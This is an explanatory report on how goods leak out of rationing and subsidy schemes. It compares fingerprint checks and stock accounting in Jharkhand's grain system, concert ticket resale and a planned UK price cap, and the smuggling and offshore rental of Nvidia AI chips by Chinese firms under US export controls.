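Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the same reform in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, as its government introduced it in 2016 and 2017. The state was going to install the machines anyway, so a lottery could decide which areas got them first. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. For several months, chance alone determined which shops required a fingerprint. The economists measured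 leakage much as the national studies do, by comparing official records of the grain sent out with what households said they received.

Requiring a fingerprint did not, by itself, reduce leakage. It made collecting rations take slightly more time and trouble for the average household. Households that had not linked an identity number to their ration card before the change received 10% less on average. Some of them may have received nothing, because a shop that follows the rules turns away households without a linked number.

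The state kept sending the dealer grain for every cardholder on his list, whatever his fingerprint machine recorded. If he turned away a family of four, he could sell their 20 kg. If he took a customer's fingerprint and gave her 4 kg instead of 5, he could keep the other kilogram even though the machine had identified her correctly. Fingerprinting prevents sales in the name of absent or invented people, so it does little where most theft consists of giving real customers less than they are owed.

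In mid-2017 the state began using the sales records to adjust deliveries. It calculated how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, based on what he had received and recorded as sold, and reduced his next delivery by that amount. Leakage now fell a great deal, but households also received significantly less grain.

Suppose a dealer gets 500 kg a month, records sales of 400 kg and sells the other 100 kg on the side. After six months, the records show 600 kg in his shop, but the shelves are empty. The state concludes that he has enough for the coming month and sends nothing. He then has no grain to sell on the side, but his customers can't get any from him either, although they did nothing wrong and the theft took place months before. The state soon suspended the policy after complaints.

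Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point. If they all lived in the study area, they made up at least one in ten of its beneficiaries. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute much of this harm to the way the state managed the change. In the example, an inspector could have spared the customers by counting the stock on the first day and starting the records from that count, but this would have meant forgiving the dealer's earlier thefts.

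### What carries over to other schemes

In Jharkhand, checking who collected the grain did less to stop diversion than accounting for how much each dealer received and sold, and both measures hurt legitimate users. Venezuela's exchange agency also relied mostly on checking buyers. KYC checks on cloud customers are identity checks too, and a cloud company that claims a subsidy for each GPU-hour it reports supplying is in much the same position as the grain dealer.

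The evidence on the fingerprint machines is stronger than the evidence on the stock accounting. The areas that got the machines first were chosen at random, so the lack of any effect on leakage is hard to attribute to other differences between areas. The stock accounting was not randomised, so the estimate of its effect relies on what changed when it began, and something else could have changed at the same time. The size and timing of the drop make it unlikely that another change explains all of it.

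Results from one state also may not hold elsewhere. Identity checks should reduce losses more where impostors and invented cardholders cause most of them. The same three economists had earlier run a large trial in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, which used biometric cards to pay wages and pensions. Leakage fell there, and they found little sign that legitimate recipients lost out. One difference is that Andhra Pradesh still let people without the new cards collect their money in the old way.

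Stock accounting relies on the quantities in the sales record, so it cannot detect a dealer who records 5 kg but hands over 4. Besides the dealer, only the customer knows how much grain was handed over. Leakage fell sharply in Chhattisgarh and Odisha several years before any shop had a fingerprint reader, possibly because people there knew what they were owed.

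## Event tickets sold below their resale price

A concert ticket is worth nothing once the concert is over, just as an hour on an AI chip is worth nothing once it has passed. Rice, by contrast, keeps for months, and dollars keep indefinitely. Ticket resellers therefore have a deadline and can be left with tickets that nobody wants. Someone also has to turn up in person to use a ticket, unlike rice or dollars, which gives the original seller a chance to check who that is.

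Concert tickets work much like a subsidy scheme in which the performer is the authority. The performer sets an official price below what many fans would pay, and the ticket company usually sells to whoever comes first.

### Why performers charge less than they could

When Charles Dickens gave readings in New York in early 1868, tickets sold out in half a day at $2 and reportedly resold for as much as $20. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, use this story to show that underpriced tickets are an old puzzle. Leslie and Sorensen (2010), in *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, list some possible reasons for the low prices. A full house may make for a better concert, cheap tickets may help to sell records and merchandise, and some artists say they want to be fair to all their fans. But none of these is a reason to let brokers have the cheap tickets, because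 when a broker resells one at the market price, the performer has given up money without saving the fan any.

Crude pricing adds to the problem. Most of the concerts that Leslie and Sorensen studied had only two price levels, although half of the venues held more than 17,000 people. The best seats at each price were the biggest bargains, and buyers were more likely to resell them.

Brokers get to these bargains first by using software that buys tickets automatically, and some pay workers overseas to solve the puzzles meant to block it. Others hire people to buy for them or have an arrangement with the artist or promoter. One British reseller bought 47,000 tickets using 127 names and 187 e-mail addresses, according to Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory*. Using many names lets a buyer get around a limit on tickets per customer, much as a Venezuelan could use several shell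 companies to apply for several allocations of dollars.

### What resale does for the match between seats and fans

Economists usually expect resale to help, because a ticket changes hands only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. But the chance of a profit also leads more people to compete for cheap tickets, and their effort, which economists call rent-seeking, produces no extra seats.

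Leslie and Sorensen illustrate the problem with three fans who want the same ticket and would gain $30, $20 and $10 from it after paying its price. Arriving early costs each fan $6, and the seller picks at random among those who arrive early. Without resale, only the first two do so, because the third would be spending $6 for a one-in-three chance of gaining $10. The winner gains $25 on average, and the two fans together spend $12 on arriving early, which leaves a net benefit of $13.

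If the winner can resell at no cost, the ticket is worth $30 to all three, because any of them can sell it to the keenest fan. All three now arrive early. The keenest fan always ends up with the ticket, but arriving early costs the three a total of $18, so the net benefit falls to $12.

To find out which effect is larger in practice, Leslie and Sorensen combined the records of Ticketmaster, the dominant ticket seller in the United States, with sales on the resale sites eBay and StubHub. Their data cover just over a million tickets to 56 large concerts by 12 artists in the summer of 2004. Buyers resold about 5% of the tickets on those two sites, and 17% at the concert with the highest resale rate. The average resold ticket had cost $90 and sold for $113, a quarter more, but the average markup was 41% because cheaper tickets tended to have larger percentage markups. Fans made 46% of the resales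 and lost money on 31% of them, while brokers lost money on 21% of theirs.

Leslie and Sorensen could not observe the same concerts without resale, so they built a model with three stages. People first decide how hard to try to be early in the queue, then choose whether to buy, and finally ticket holders can sell to people who missed out. The economists adjusted the model until its simulated concerts resembled the real ones in how fast tickets sold, how many people resold them and at what prices. Fans hurry more when tickets are a bargain, so the speed of sales helped show how burdensome they find hurrying. The economists then made resale prohibitively expensive in the model and compared the results.

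*Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimates that resale raised the total value of the seats to the people who used them by 5% on average. Rent-seeking and the costs of reselling used up a third of that gain, leaving a net gain of a little over 3%. A 2010 draft of the paper put the gain at only 1%, with more than half of it lost. The difference suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the details of the model.

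The gain is small partly because the keenest fans tried hardest to get in early, which already made the original sale far better than a lottery. It is also small because reselling took time and trouble, which the draft estimates was equivalent to losing about $61 for an ordinary fan.

A transfer from an approved holder to someone else is not always a loss, and a scheme meant to get a good to those who value it most may even benefit from some leakage. But "value" here means willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as need, as Weitzman's comparison of prices and rationing showed. When the draft simulates free and easy resale, resellers' gains exceed the total gain from resale, and the people who attend the concerts lose the most. If a scheme exists to keep certain buyers out, their willingness to pay more does not justify letting them in.

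### Selling at the market price

A seller can remove the profit from resale by charging what the tickets are worth. Ticketmaster tried this from 2003 by auctioning a small number of the best seats at some concerts. The highest bidders got the best seats, and each paid their own bid.

Bhave and Budish studied the auctions for 576 concerts on 22 tours in 2007. Ticketmaster sold similar seats at a fixed price alongside the auctions, so the researchers knew what each auctioned seat would otherwise have cost. They then looked up eBay prices for tickets in the same section and row, and found matches for 464 of the concerts.

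| | At face value | At auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a ticket | $145 | $274 |
| Average profit from reselling it | $136 | $6 |
| Revenue from all the auctioned tickets | $8.5m | $16.9m |

The remaining $6 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bidders who had won at least ten auctions, many of them probably brokers, made $19 a ticket, which may be no more than a normal return for their time and risk. The published version, *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Budish and Bhave 2023), also reports that the auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from the auctioned seats. Those seats were among the best in the house, where underpricing is most severe, so auctioning every seat would probably raise revenue by a smaller percentage.

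The auctions moved the brokers' profit to the performer, but fans paid about as much as they would have paid a broker. In an interview for AEA Research Highlights (2023), Budish said that preventing resale might be a better way for artists to reward their most devoted fans. An auction stops diversion by removing the subsidy, so it doesn't suit an authority that wants to provide one.

By the summer of 2017, Bhave and Budish could find no concert tours that still used Ticketmaster's auctions. They suspect that fans prefer the simplicity of fixed prices and find ticket auctions distasteful. Ticketmaster also had less reason to eliminate resale by then, because it ran its own resale services in a market where fees were 20–25% of the resale price.

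Posted prices that vary with demand have done better. All 30 Major League Baseball teams varied their prices by game in 2017, and on average the most expensive date cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. The Broadway musical *Hamilton* based the price of some of its best seats on resale prices. It also sold 46 seats a night for $10 each to lottery winners, who were not allowed to resell them.

### Tying the ticket to a person

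*Hamilton*'s $10 seats show how a seller can keep a price low without attracting brokers by letting only the winner use the ticket. Miley Cyrus tried this on a larger scale for her 2009 tour. Tickets for her 2007 tour had cost at most $64 and sold out in about twelve minutes, and some then appeared on resale sites for more than $2,000. In 2009, prices were again below the market level, but each ticket was tied to the credit card used to buy it, and the buyer had to present the card at the door. Zou and Jiang (2020), in *Integration of Primary and Resale Platforms*, add that the venue also asked for photo identification. These checks made resale elsewhere very difficult, though one tour is not enough to measure the effect.

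The check works because it happens at the moment of use, when the person who shows the card takes the seat. By contrast, Venezuela's exchange agency checked travellers before they spent their dollars, and a fingerprint in Jharkhand didn't show how much grain the customer received. A broker could in principle meet his customers at the concert door and walk in with them, but he could do this at only one door at a time.

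A ticket can be bound to its buyer and still be resold. Fans could resell Cyrus tickets through Ticketmaster, which could change the holder's details in its own database. The issuer then controls the resale market, can decide what prices to allow, and gains power over its competitors. Fan Freedom, a lobbying group that eBay and StubHub helped fund, has campaigned to make non-transferable tickets illegal.

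The main drawback of a strict ban on resale is that tickets go to waste. At the 2012 London Olympics, a large share of the tickets had gone to corporate sponsors, who often discovered at the last minute that they couldn't attend. They couldn't resell their tickets, so large blocks of seats stayed empty.

Airlines, which also tie tickets to names, deal with this through refunds and cancellation fees. An event could take tickets back and resell them at the official price. The refund would have to be large enough to get people to return their tickets, but not so large that speculators could buy in bulk and return whatever they failed to sell.

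### Capping the resale price

The British government wants to let people resell tickets but forbid them to make a profit. It proposed the ban in November 2025, according to Capital FM's *UK government bans reselling concert tickets higher than face value* (2026). Despite that headline, the ban was still only a plan in early December 2026. In September a minister promised to publish a draft bill for a parliamentary committee to examine. TicketNews' *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap as Primary Market Competition Concerns Remain* (2026) reported that Parliament rejected a separate cap for sports tickets in November, after ministers argued that their own bill would cover more events. On 1 December the government dropped the draft stage and said it would introduce the bill within weeks.

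Under the planned ban on ticket touting, resellers could charge no more than the original price plus unavoidable fees, and nobody could resell more tickets than the original seller allowed them to buy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking the rules. The CMA has found that typical resale markups can exceed 50%, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026).

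Brokers who obeyed such a cap would have no reason to buy tickets, because they could at most get their money back. A fan who fell ill could still pass the ticket on, which would avoid the empty seats of 2012. But many people would still be willing to pay more than face value, so sellers would have a reason to collect the difference in some other way. In *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, the first draft of their study, Leslie and Sorensen (2007) noticed tickets that sold at or below face value but had exorbitant shipping fees.

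The British plan addresses some of these tricks. It would cap resale platforms' fees and stop sellers from forcing buyers to take another product with the ticket. It would also cover social media companies, so that touts could not move there. But according to Lewis Silkin's *Ticket Touting To Be Banned Sooner Than Expected* (2026), platforms would not have to enforce the limit on the number of tickets or verify anything about a ticket except its original price.

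American experience with resale laws is not encouraging. Twelve US states restricted ticket resale in 2004, but the authorities rarely enforced the rules. Leslie and Sorensen cite a study by Elfenbein of American football tickets, which found that stricter laws led to fewer resales at higher prices and markups. We would expect this if a law makes resale riskier without stopping it. Britain may do better, because it can fine a few large platforms instead of pursuing thousands of sellers.

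The resale site viagogo objects that the law would strengthen Ticketmaster and do nothing about original sales, which viagogo estimates account for 94% of tickets bought. Viagogo has an obvious interest in making this argument, but a parliamentary committee has also raised concerns about competition in live music.

A cap would also give up some of the better matching that Leslie and Sorensen measured, because a seller who can't charge more has no reason to look for the keenest buyer. In return, most brokers would probably stop competing for tickets on the first day. A performer who kept prices low so that ordinary fans could come would probably be happy with that trade.

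## Nvidia servers in China: licensed sales and smuggled supply

A server may change hands several times before anyone uses it, which makes its end user hard to check. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a US Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Losses of Indian ration grain similarly occur mostly after it has left the government's depot.

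Chinese companies can also buy some Nvidia chips with permission from the US and Chinese governments, but this legal channel supplied very little in 2026. Legal sales should take business from smugglers, since few firms would pay extra for an illegal machine if they could get a decent legal one.

### The terms of a licence

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the best AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell outside the rules, and in 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government blocked in 2025 and then allowed again.

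In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20. Newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, stayed off limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set out the detailed terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had reviewed applications for such chips with a "presumption of denial". It now decides case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the official measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets the memory limit at 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the B300 exceeds it at 8,000.

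The exporter must also show that Chinese sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number customers have received for use in the United States, so Nvidia could send 500,000 H200s to China only after delivering a million at home. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, to confirm that they are no faster than stated in the application.

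Other conditions concern people who use the chips without owning them, since a military laboratory in another city could use a licensed server in Shanghai remotely. The buyer must therefore run know-your-customer checks on its own customers, and the application must list remote users located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications, but it may find it hard to check who logs in to a data centre in China.

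The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to put the same H200s in a Singapore data centre still faced a presumption of denial.

The government also charges a 25% duty. Each H200 travels from the factory to the United States for inspection, and officials collect the duty there before the chip goes on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The duty apparently did not make smuggled chips cheaper than licensed ones. Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan ($214,000) for a module of eight H200s, roughly 15% less than the grey-market price, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report that cites Reuters. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips, while Nvidia had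 about 700,000 in stock.

### Why so few H200s arrived

In April 2026 The Standard reported that no H200s had yet shipped to China. The US and Chinese governments had both approved the sales, but their disagreement about the conditions helped to hold them up.

The Chinese government also did not want its companies to depend on American technology. In August 2025 it told them to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns, which left about 700,000 H20s idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and what for. The officials considered allowing imports only to companies that also bought Chinese chips. In January 2026, the government reportedly told tech companies to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells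 tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*).

By July the government had relaxed its position slightly, and officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, with total approvals possibly below 200,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

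China's import approvals amount to a second licensed access scheme on top of the American one, and they carry their own premium. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier and four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for the eight-chip module. A company with permission to import could make millions of yuan by reselling one, much as a Venezuelan importer could by reselling its dollars. This premium is weak evidence about American enforcement, because the United States had already agreed to sell the chips.

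The 6 million yuan was an asking price, and at least one buyer seems to have paid less. On 21 October a university's procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. A complete server contains other expensive parts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to treat traders' quotes with caution.

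### The price of a B300 server

Nobody can legally export a B300 server to China, so its price there is a closer measure of the American export controls' effect. Most of the price quotes come from unnamed traders. The source for late November is Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, which relays a New York Post report. The source for December is Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a blog post that relays what three resellers told the South China Morning Post.

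| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan ($589,000) | $500,000 | 18% | The Standard; Thubron for the dollar conversion |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan ($1m) | $550,000 | 82% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | $400,000 | 175% | Thubron |
| October 2026 | $2.8m | $600,000 | 367% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November 2026 | $3m | $550,000 | 445% | Hindustan Times |
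| Early December 2026 | 22m yuan ($3m) | $770,000 to $1.2m | 150% to 290% | Freedom Bunker |

The Chinese price barely changed between the last two rows, but the premium fell by a third or more because the American estimate rose. That estimate depends on which company built the server and whose listings the reporter used. The June premium is uncertain for the same reason. The American price fell from $550,000 in April to $400,000 in June for no obvious reason, and at the April price the June premium would be 100%.

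Each Chinese quote is weak evidence on its own. The New York Post took some of its prices from videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and could not verify the offers. People in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers. But different news organisations using different sources have reported prices that consistently rise over time. The resellers behind the December figure also remembered a price of about 15 million yuan a few months earlier, which fits between the June and October quotes.

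Some of the best evidence for the high prices is a loan from a Shanghai bank. Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a full rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 chips, to a Shanghai data centre, and found that a local firm had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan. The loan comes to about $194,000 per chip, whereas a B300 bought as part of a server costs between $96,000 and $150,000 in the United States. The bank would probably not have lent that much against the rack if it expected to resell the rack at the American price, though the firm's other assets may also have reassured it.

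Rental prices inside China are harder to reconcile with the highest quotes. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, before electricity and other costs. An owner who paid 22 million yuan would need nearly 600,000 yuan a month to recover the price as quickly. One reseller said that rents rose by almost 10% after mid-November. Unless rents have roughly tripled since April, a server at 22 million yuan is a poor investment, and few buyers may be paying that much.

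### Enforcement or demand

The March 2026 prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, looks like a good test of whether enforcement raises the price. After his arrest, traders had less to sell and the price rose sharply. The Next Web (2026) traces the turning point in the surge directly to the arrest.

But the price had been climbing since the start of the year, and demand was growing quickly. The AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that customers used six or seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.) The two causes occurred at the same time, and both were mostly specific to China, since the American price rose by only 10% over the same months.

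Another way to separate the effects of demand and enforcement is to look at chips that buyers do not need to smuggle. The price of the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that complies with the export rules, has reportedly doubled in China, and the price of the H200 server tripled even though the United States now licenses the chip. Fear of US prosecution cannot directly explain either increase, so demand must have played some part. However, supply was also short in both cases, because Nvidia had discontinued the card and the Chinese government was holding back the H200. A crackdown on B300 smuggling would also increase demand for these alternatives, because buyers who could not get a B300 would turn to them.

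The largest increase came between June and October, when the quoted B300 price rose from about 8 million yuan to about 20 million. By then the Commerce Department had made clear that a sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence, and authorities had raided Nvidia's Taipei office in July. Nvidia had also shortened its list of authorised buyers, which left fewer companies from which smugglers could get new servers. Tom's Hardware reports that the list also encouraged Chinese groups to lease chips instead of buying them from smugglers.

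The November rule on remote access came after most of this increase.

Sales volume is the best clue to the balance between enforcement and demand, and resellers say they have little to sell. Two told the South China Morning Post that deliveries took several weeks or longer. A third, in Shenzhen, said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" for purchase and rent. Another trader told the New York Post that current supplies could run out within two or three months. Low sales would point to enforcement, but these accounts are not conclusive, because resellers also run out when demand rises, and a trader selling a $3 million server has an incentive to exaggerate its scarcity.

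### What Nvidia can check after a sale

A list of approved buyers works like the identity checks in Venezuela and Jharkhand. It can exclude a shell company, but it does not show what a genuine buyer's own customers do with a server. Nvidia has therefore developed a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence and now requires it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners. A cloud company that reports where its chips are gives Nvidia something like the stock accounts that reduced grain theft in Jharkhand.

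Servers are easier to trace than dollars or rice because each has a serial number, and an owner who wants a warranty repair has to identify the machine. But tracing often happens late. By the time Bloomberg found the rack in Shanghai, a bank had already lent money against it.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Both statements can be true even if large numbers of chips are smuggled, because an honest buyer may resell them to someone who diverts them. But a company that profits from every sale has little reason to look hard for such resales unless regulators or the threat of punishment force it to.

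### How many chips get through

Prosecutors put the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme at $2.5 billion. If the servers were all B300s at the late-2025 American price of $500,000 each, that would be 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips. If they were older models costing, say, $300,000 each, it would be about 67,000 chips. These estimates are rough because they depend on an allegation and an assumed price. The sales may also have been spread over more than one year.

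China's total supply of AI chips in 2026 may reach 3.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware, with 1.6 million from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon. The chips in the alleged scheme would be between 1% and 2% of that total. Counting chips understates the importance of smuggling, because a B300 is more powerful than a typical Chinese chip. If one B300 matched three Chinese chips, 40,000 B300s would equal a little over 3% of the year's supply.

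The street trade appears to be smaller. The trader who spoke to the New York Post claimed that people in the business had earned about $15 million a month from B300s and other chips. If that was one seller's revenue, it equals five B300 servers a month at $3 million each. If it was profit, and the seller kept the whole October price gap of $2.2 million per server, it equals about seven. At those rates, 60 to 80 sellers would need a year to sell 5,000 servers. One corrupt insider at a manufacturer may therefore matter more than dozens of dealers in Shenzhen, although such insiders may also supply the dealers.

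Some of the smuggled chips may not stay in China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) mentions a Shenzhen vendor who says Russians and Iranians also buy Nvidia chips from him.

### Legal cards as a substitute

Chinese companies have bought far more chips legally than the alleged Supermicro scheme could have supplied. They bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026. These cards are mostly useful for simpler work, such as prefill, when a model processes a prompt before generating an answer.

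ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the next model, the RTX Pro 5500, at about $11,400 each. A B300 reads its memory 5.7 times as fast, so it would take about 46 of the cards to match the memory speed of a server with eight B300s. They would cost around $520,000, about a sixth of the $3 million that traders ask for the server. But the cards lack NVLink, the fast connection that lets Nvidia's data-centre chips work together, so they are a poor replacement for the server when training a large model.

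The legal cards are also in short supply. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million, while Nvidia can reportedly make at most 3 million in 2027. Its partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they first asked for. Buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the orders probably exaggerate demand. They still suggest that many companies prefer a weaker legal card to an expensive smuggled server.

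### What the hardware controls achieve

Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 far exceeds 5 million. Even if smugglers moved five times as many chips as the Supermicro estimate suggests, they would have met only 4% to 7% of that demand. But 40,000 chips would fill five clusters of the size Moonshot wanted in Europe, so smuggling could still supply the most advanced laboratories. The controls limit the country's total computing power much more effectively than they keep chips from a few determined buyers.

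By December 2026 those buyers paid between 2.5 and 5.6 times the American price for B300 hardware, up from about 1.2 times in late 2025. In 2024, however, a server with eight restricted A100 chips rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Companies could import A100s legally until 2022, so smuggling may not explain the low rent, but the ban on new sales had clearly not made those chips expensive to use.

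Renting abroad could be far cheaper. At the American rate of about $7.19 per GPU-hour, $3 million would rent eight B300s continuously for six years, so a Chinese company able to rent at close to that rate had little need to buy a smuggled server.

Smuggling has done little harm to the American users the licensing scheme is supposed to serve. Nvidia cannot meet all its orders, so a smuggled server probably makes another buyer wait longer. But most estimates of the American price rose only 10% to 20% in a year, which growing demand elsewhere could easily explain. The scheme's approved Chinese buyers of H200s fared much worse. Several received about 10,000 chips each, while 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them in.

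## Chinese firms renting restricted chips abroad, 2022 to October 2026

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. An operator from another country bought the chips, installed them in a country such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Japan, and rented the company access over the internet. The Information reported that Google, Microsoft and many smaller cloud companies offered such rentals to Chinese firms at data centres outside China.

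Chinese firms that rented chips abroad only had to move data and finished models across the border. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers to process it, according to Asia Times. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their leading models, Qwen and Doubao, at least partly in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* adds that a firm can then run the finished model at home on Chinese chips. But private data about Chinese users is not allowed to leave the country, so training on it has to happen in China.

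### Why renting was legal

US export rules mainly regulate where exporters send a chip and place few limits on who uses it there. Nvidia could typically ship to Malaysia without a licence, though it still had to vet the buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Since November 2023, shipments to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even when the chips go to another country, so for a Chinese firm to use them without a licence, another company had to own them. BIS left rentals out of that requirement and only asked for comments on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*.

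Chinese firms could even rent chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that a sale to a company operating there is not an export, which left BIS with few ways to restrict remote use. BIS had more power over data centres abroad because it could add conditions about cloud customers to each export licence. It had not generally used this power, although its January 2026 policy on the H200 required exporters to list some remote users. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before it took effect.

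Whether such rentals count as a grey market depends on what the officials who wrote the rules intended. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". That explains why a Malaysian cloud company is allowed to own Nvidia chips, but it doesn't show that any US official wanted ByteDance to be its main customer.

### The contracts

The best-documented contracts involve Datasection, a Japanese company that sold marketing services before it moved into AI data centres. Datasection (2025) announced that it had bought 625 servers with 5,000 B200 chips for a site in Osaka. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) said that one of the world's largest cloud companies would use the servers under an agreement through a partner, NowNaw Japan. Datasection did not name the customer, but people familiar with the deal told the Financial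 Times that it was Tencent, according to Wccftech.

Only the 5,000 chips in Osaka are B200s, though Tan describes this as a deal for 15,000 B200s. The other 10,000 are B300s for a data centre in Sydney, according to Lee and Chen in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) gives the value and length of both contracts.

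ByteDance's lease from Nscale, a British cloud company, also has some documentary support. The paperwork for Nscale's planned US share listing lists a major customer called Spring. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) identifies Spring as ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary.

The evidence for the other leases is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. Citing unnamed sources, it also reported that ByteDance would use Aolani Cloud's huge new cluster in Malaysia. Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware, and it was unclear who would pay for the expansion. Reuters could not verify a Financial Times report that Tencent had leased chips from the American company Oracle, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from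 US tech firm Oracle* (2026).

The last row of the table concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation.

| Customer and operator | Date | Chips | Value and term | Price per GPU-hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesian data centre | Reported November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | Unknown | Unknown | Press report |
| Tencent, Datasection (Osaka) | July 2025 | 5,000 B200s | $406m, 3 years | $3.09 | Company notices; unnamed sources for Tencent's role |
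| Tencent, Datasection (Sydney) | 2025 | First 10,000 B300s | $800m, 3 years | $3.04 | Company statements; unnamed sources for Tencent's role |
| ByteDance, Nscale (Norway) | Reported September 2026 | Over 2,000 B200s | Unknown | Unknown | Share-listing papers |
| ByteDance, Aolani (Malaysia) | Reported 2026 | About 36,000 B200s | Hardware worth $2.5bn; rent unknown | Unknown | Unnamed sources; Nvidia raised no objection |
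| Tencent, Oracle (Southeast Asia) | Reported September 2026 | About 100,000, model unknown | $7bn, 5 years | $1.60 | Unnamed sources |
| Alibaba's unit Apex, Megaspeed | 2024–25 | 1,055 systems | $3.64bn in deposits and orders; term unknown | Unknown | Internal documents |

The hourly price per chip is the contract's value divided by the number of chips, then by the hours in the term. For Osaka, that is $406 million divided by 5,000 chips, then by 26,280 hours. The Sydney price would be lower if the $800 million also covers chips that Datasection adds later.

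Oracle's price looks too low for the newest chips. At the price Datasection paid, 100,000 B200s would cost $5.44 billion, or 78% of the reported value of the lease, before Oracle paid for buildings, networking or electricity. Tom's Hardware suspects that Tencent is renting older Nvidia chips or chips from another company. Tencent reportedly paid about 30% upfront, which would reduce Oracle's financing costs and might have earned Tencent a discount.

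Leaving out Megaspeed, the leases in the table cover about 155,000 chips, nearly four times the rough estimate of 40,000 for the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme. They equal about 4% of the 3.5 million AI chips that China may obtain in 2026. The share of Chinese AI computing that comes from abroad could be much higher, because the list is incomplete and one Blackwell chip does the work of several Chinese chips. It could be lower for now if operators haven't yet installed some of the chips. A better estimate is difficult because cloud companies rarely name their Chinese customers.

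### Megaspeed

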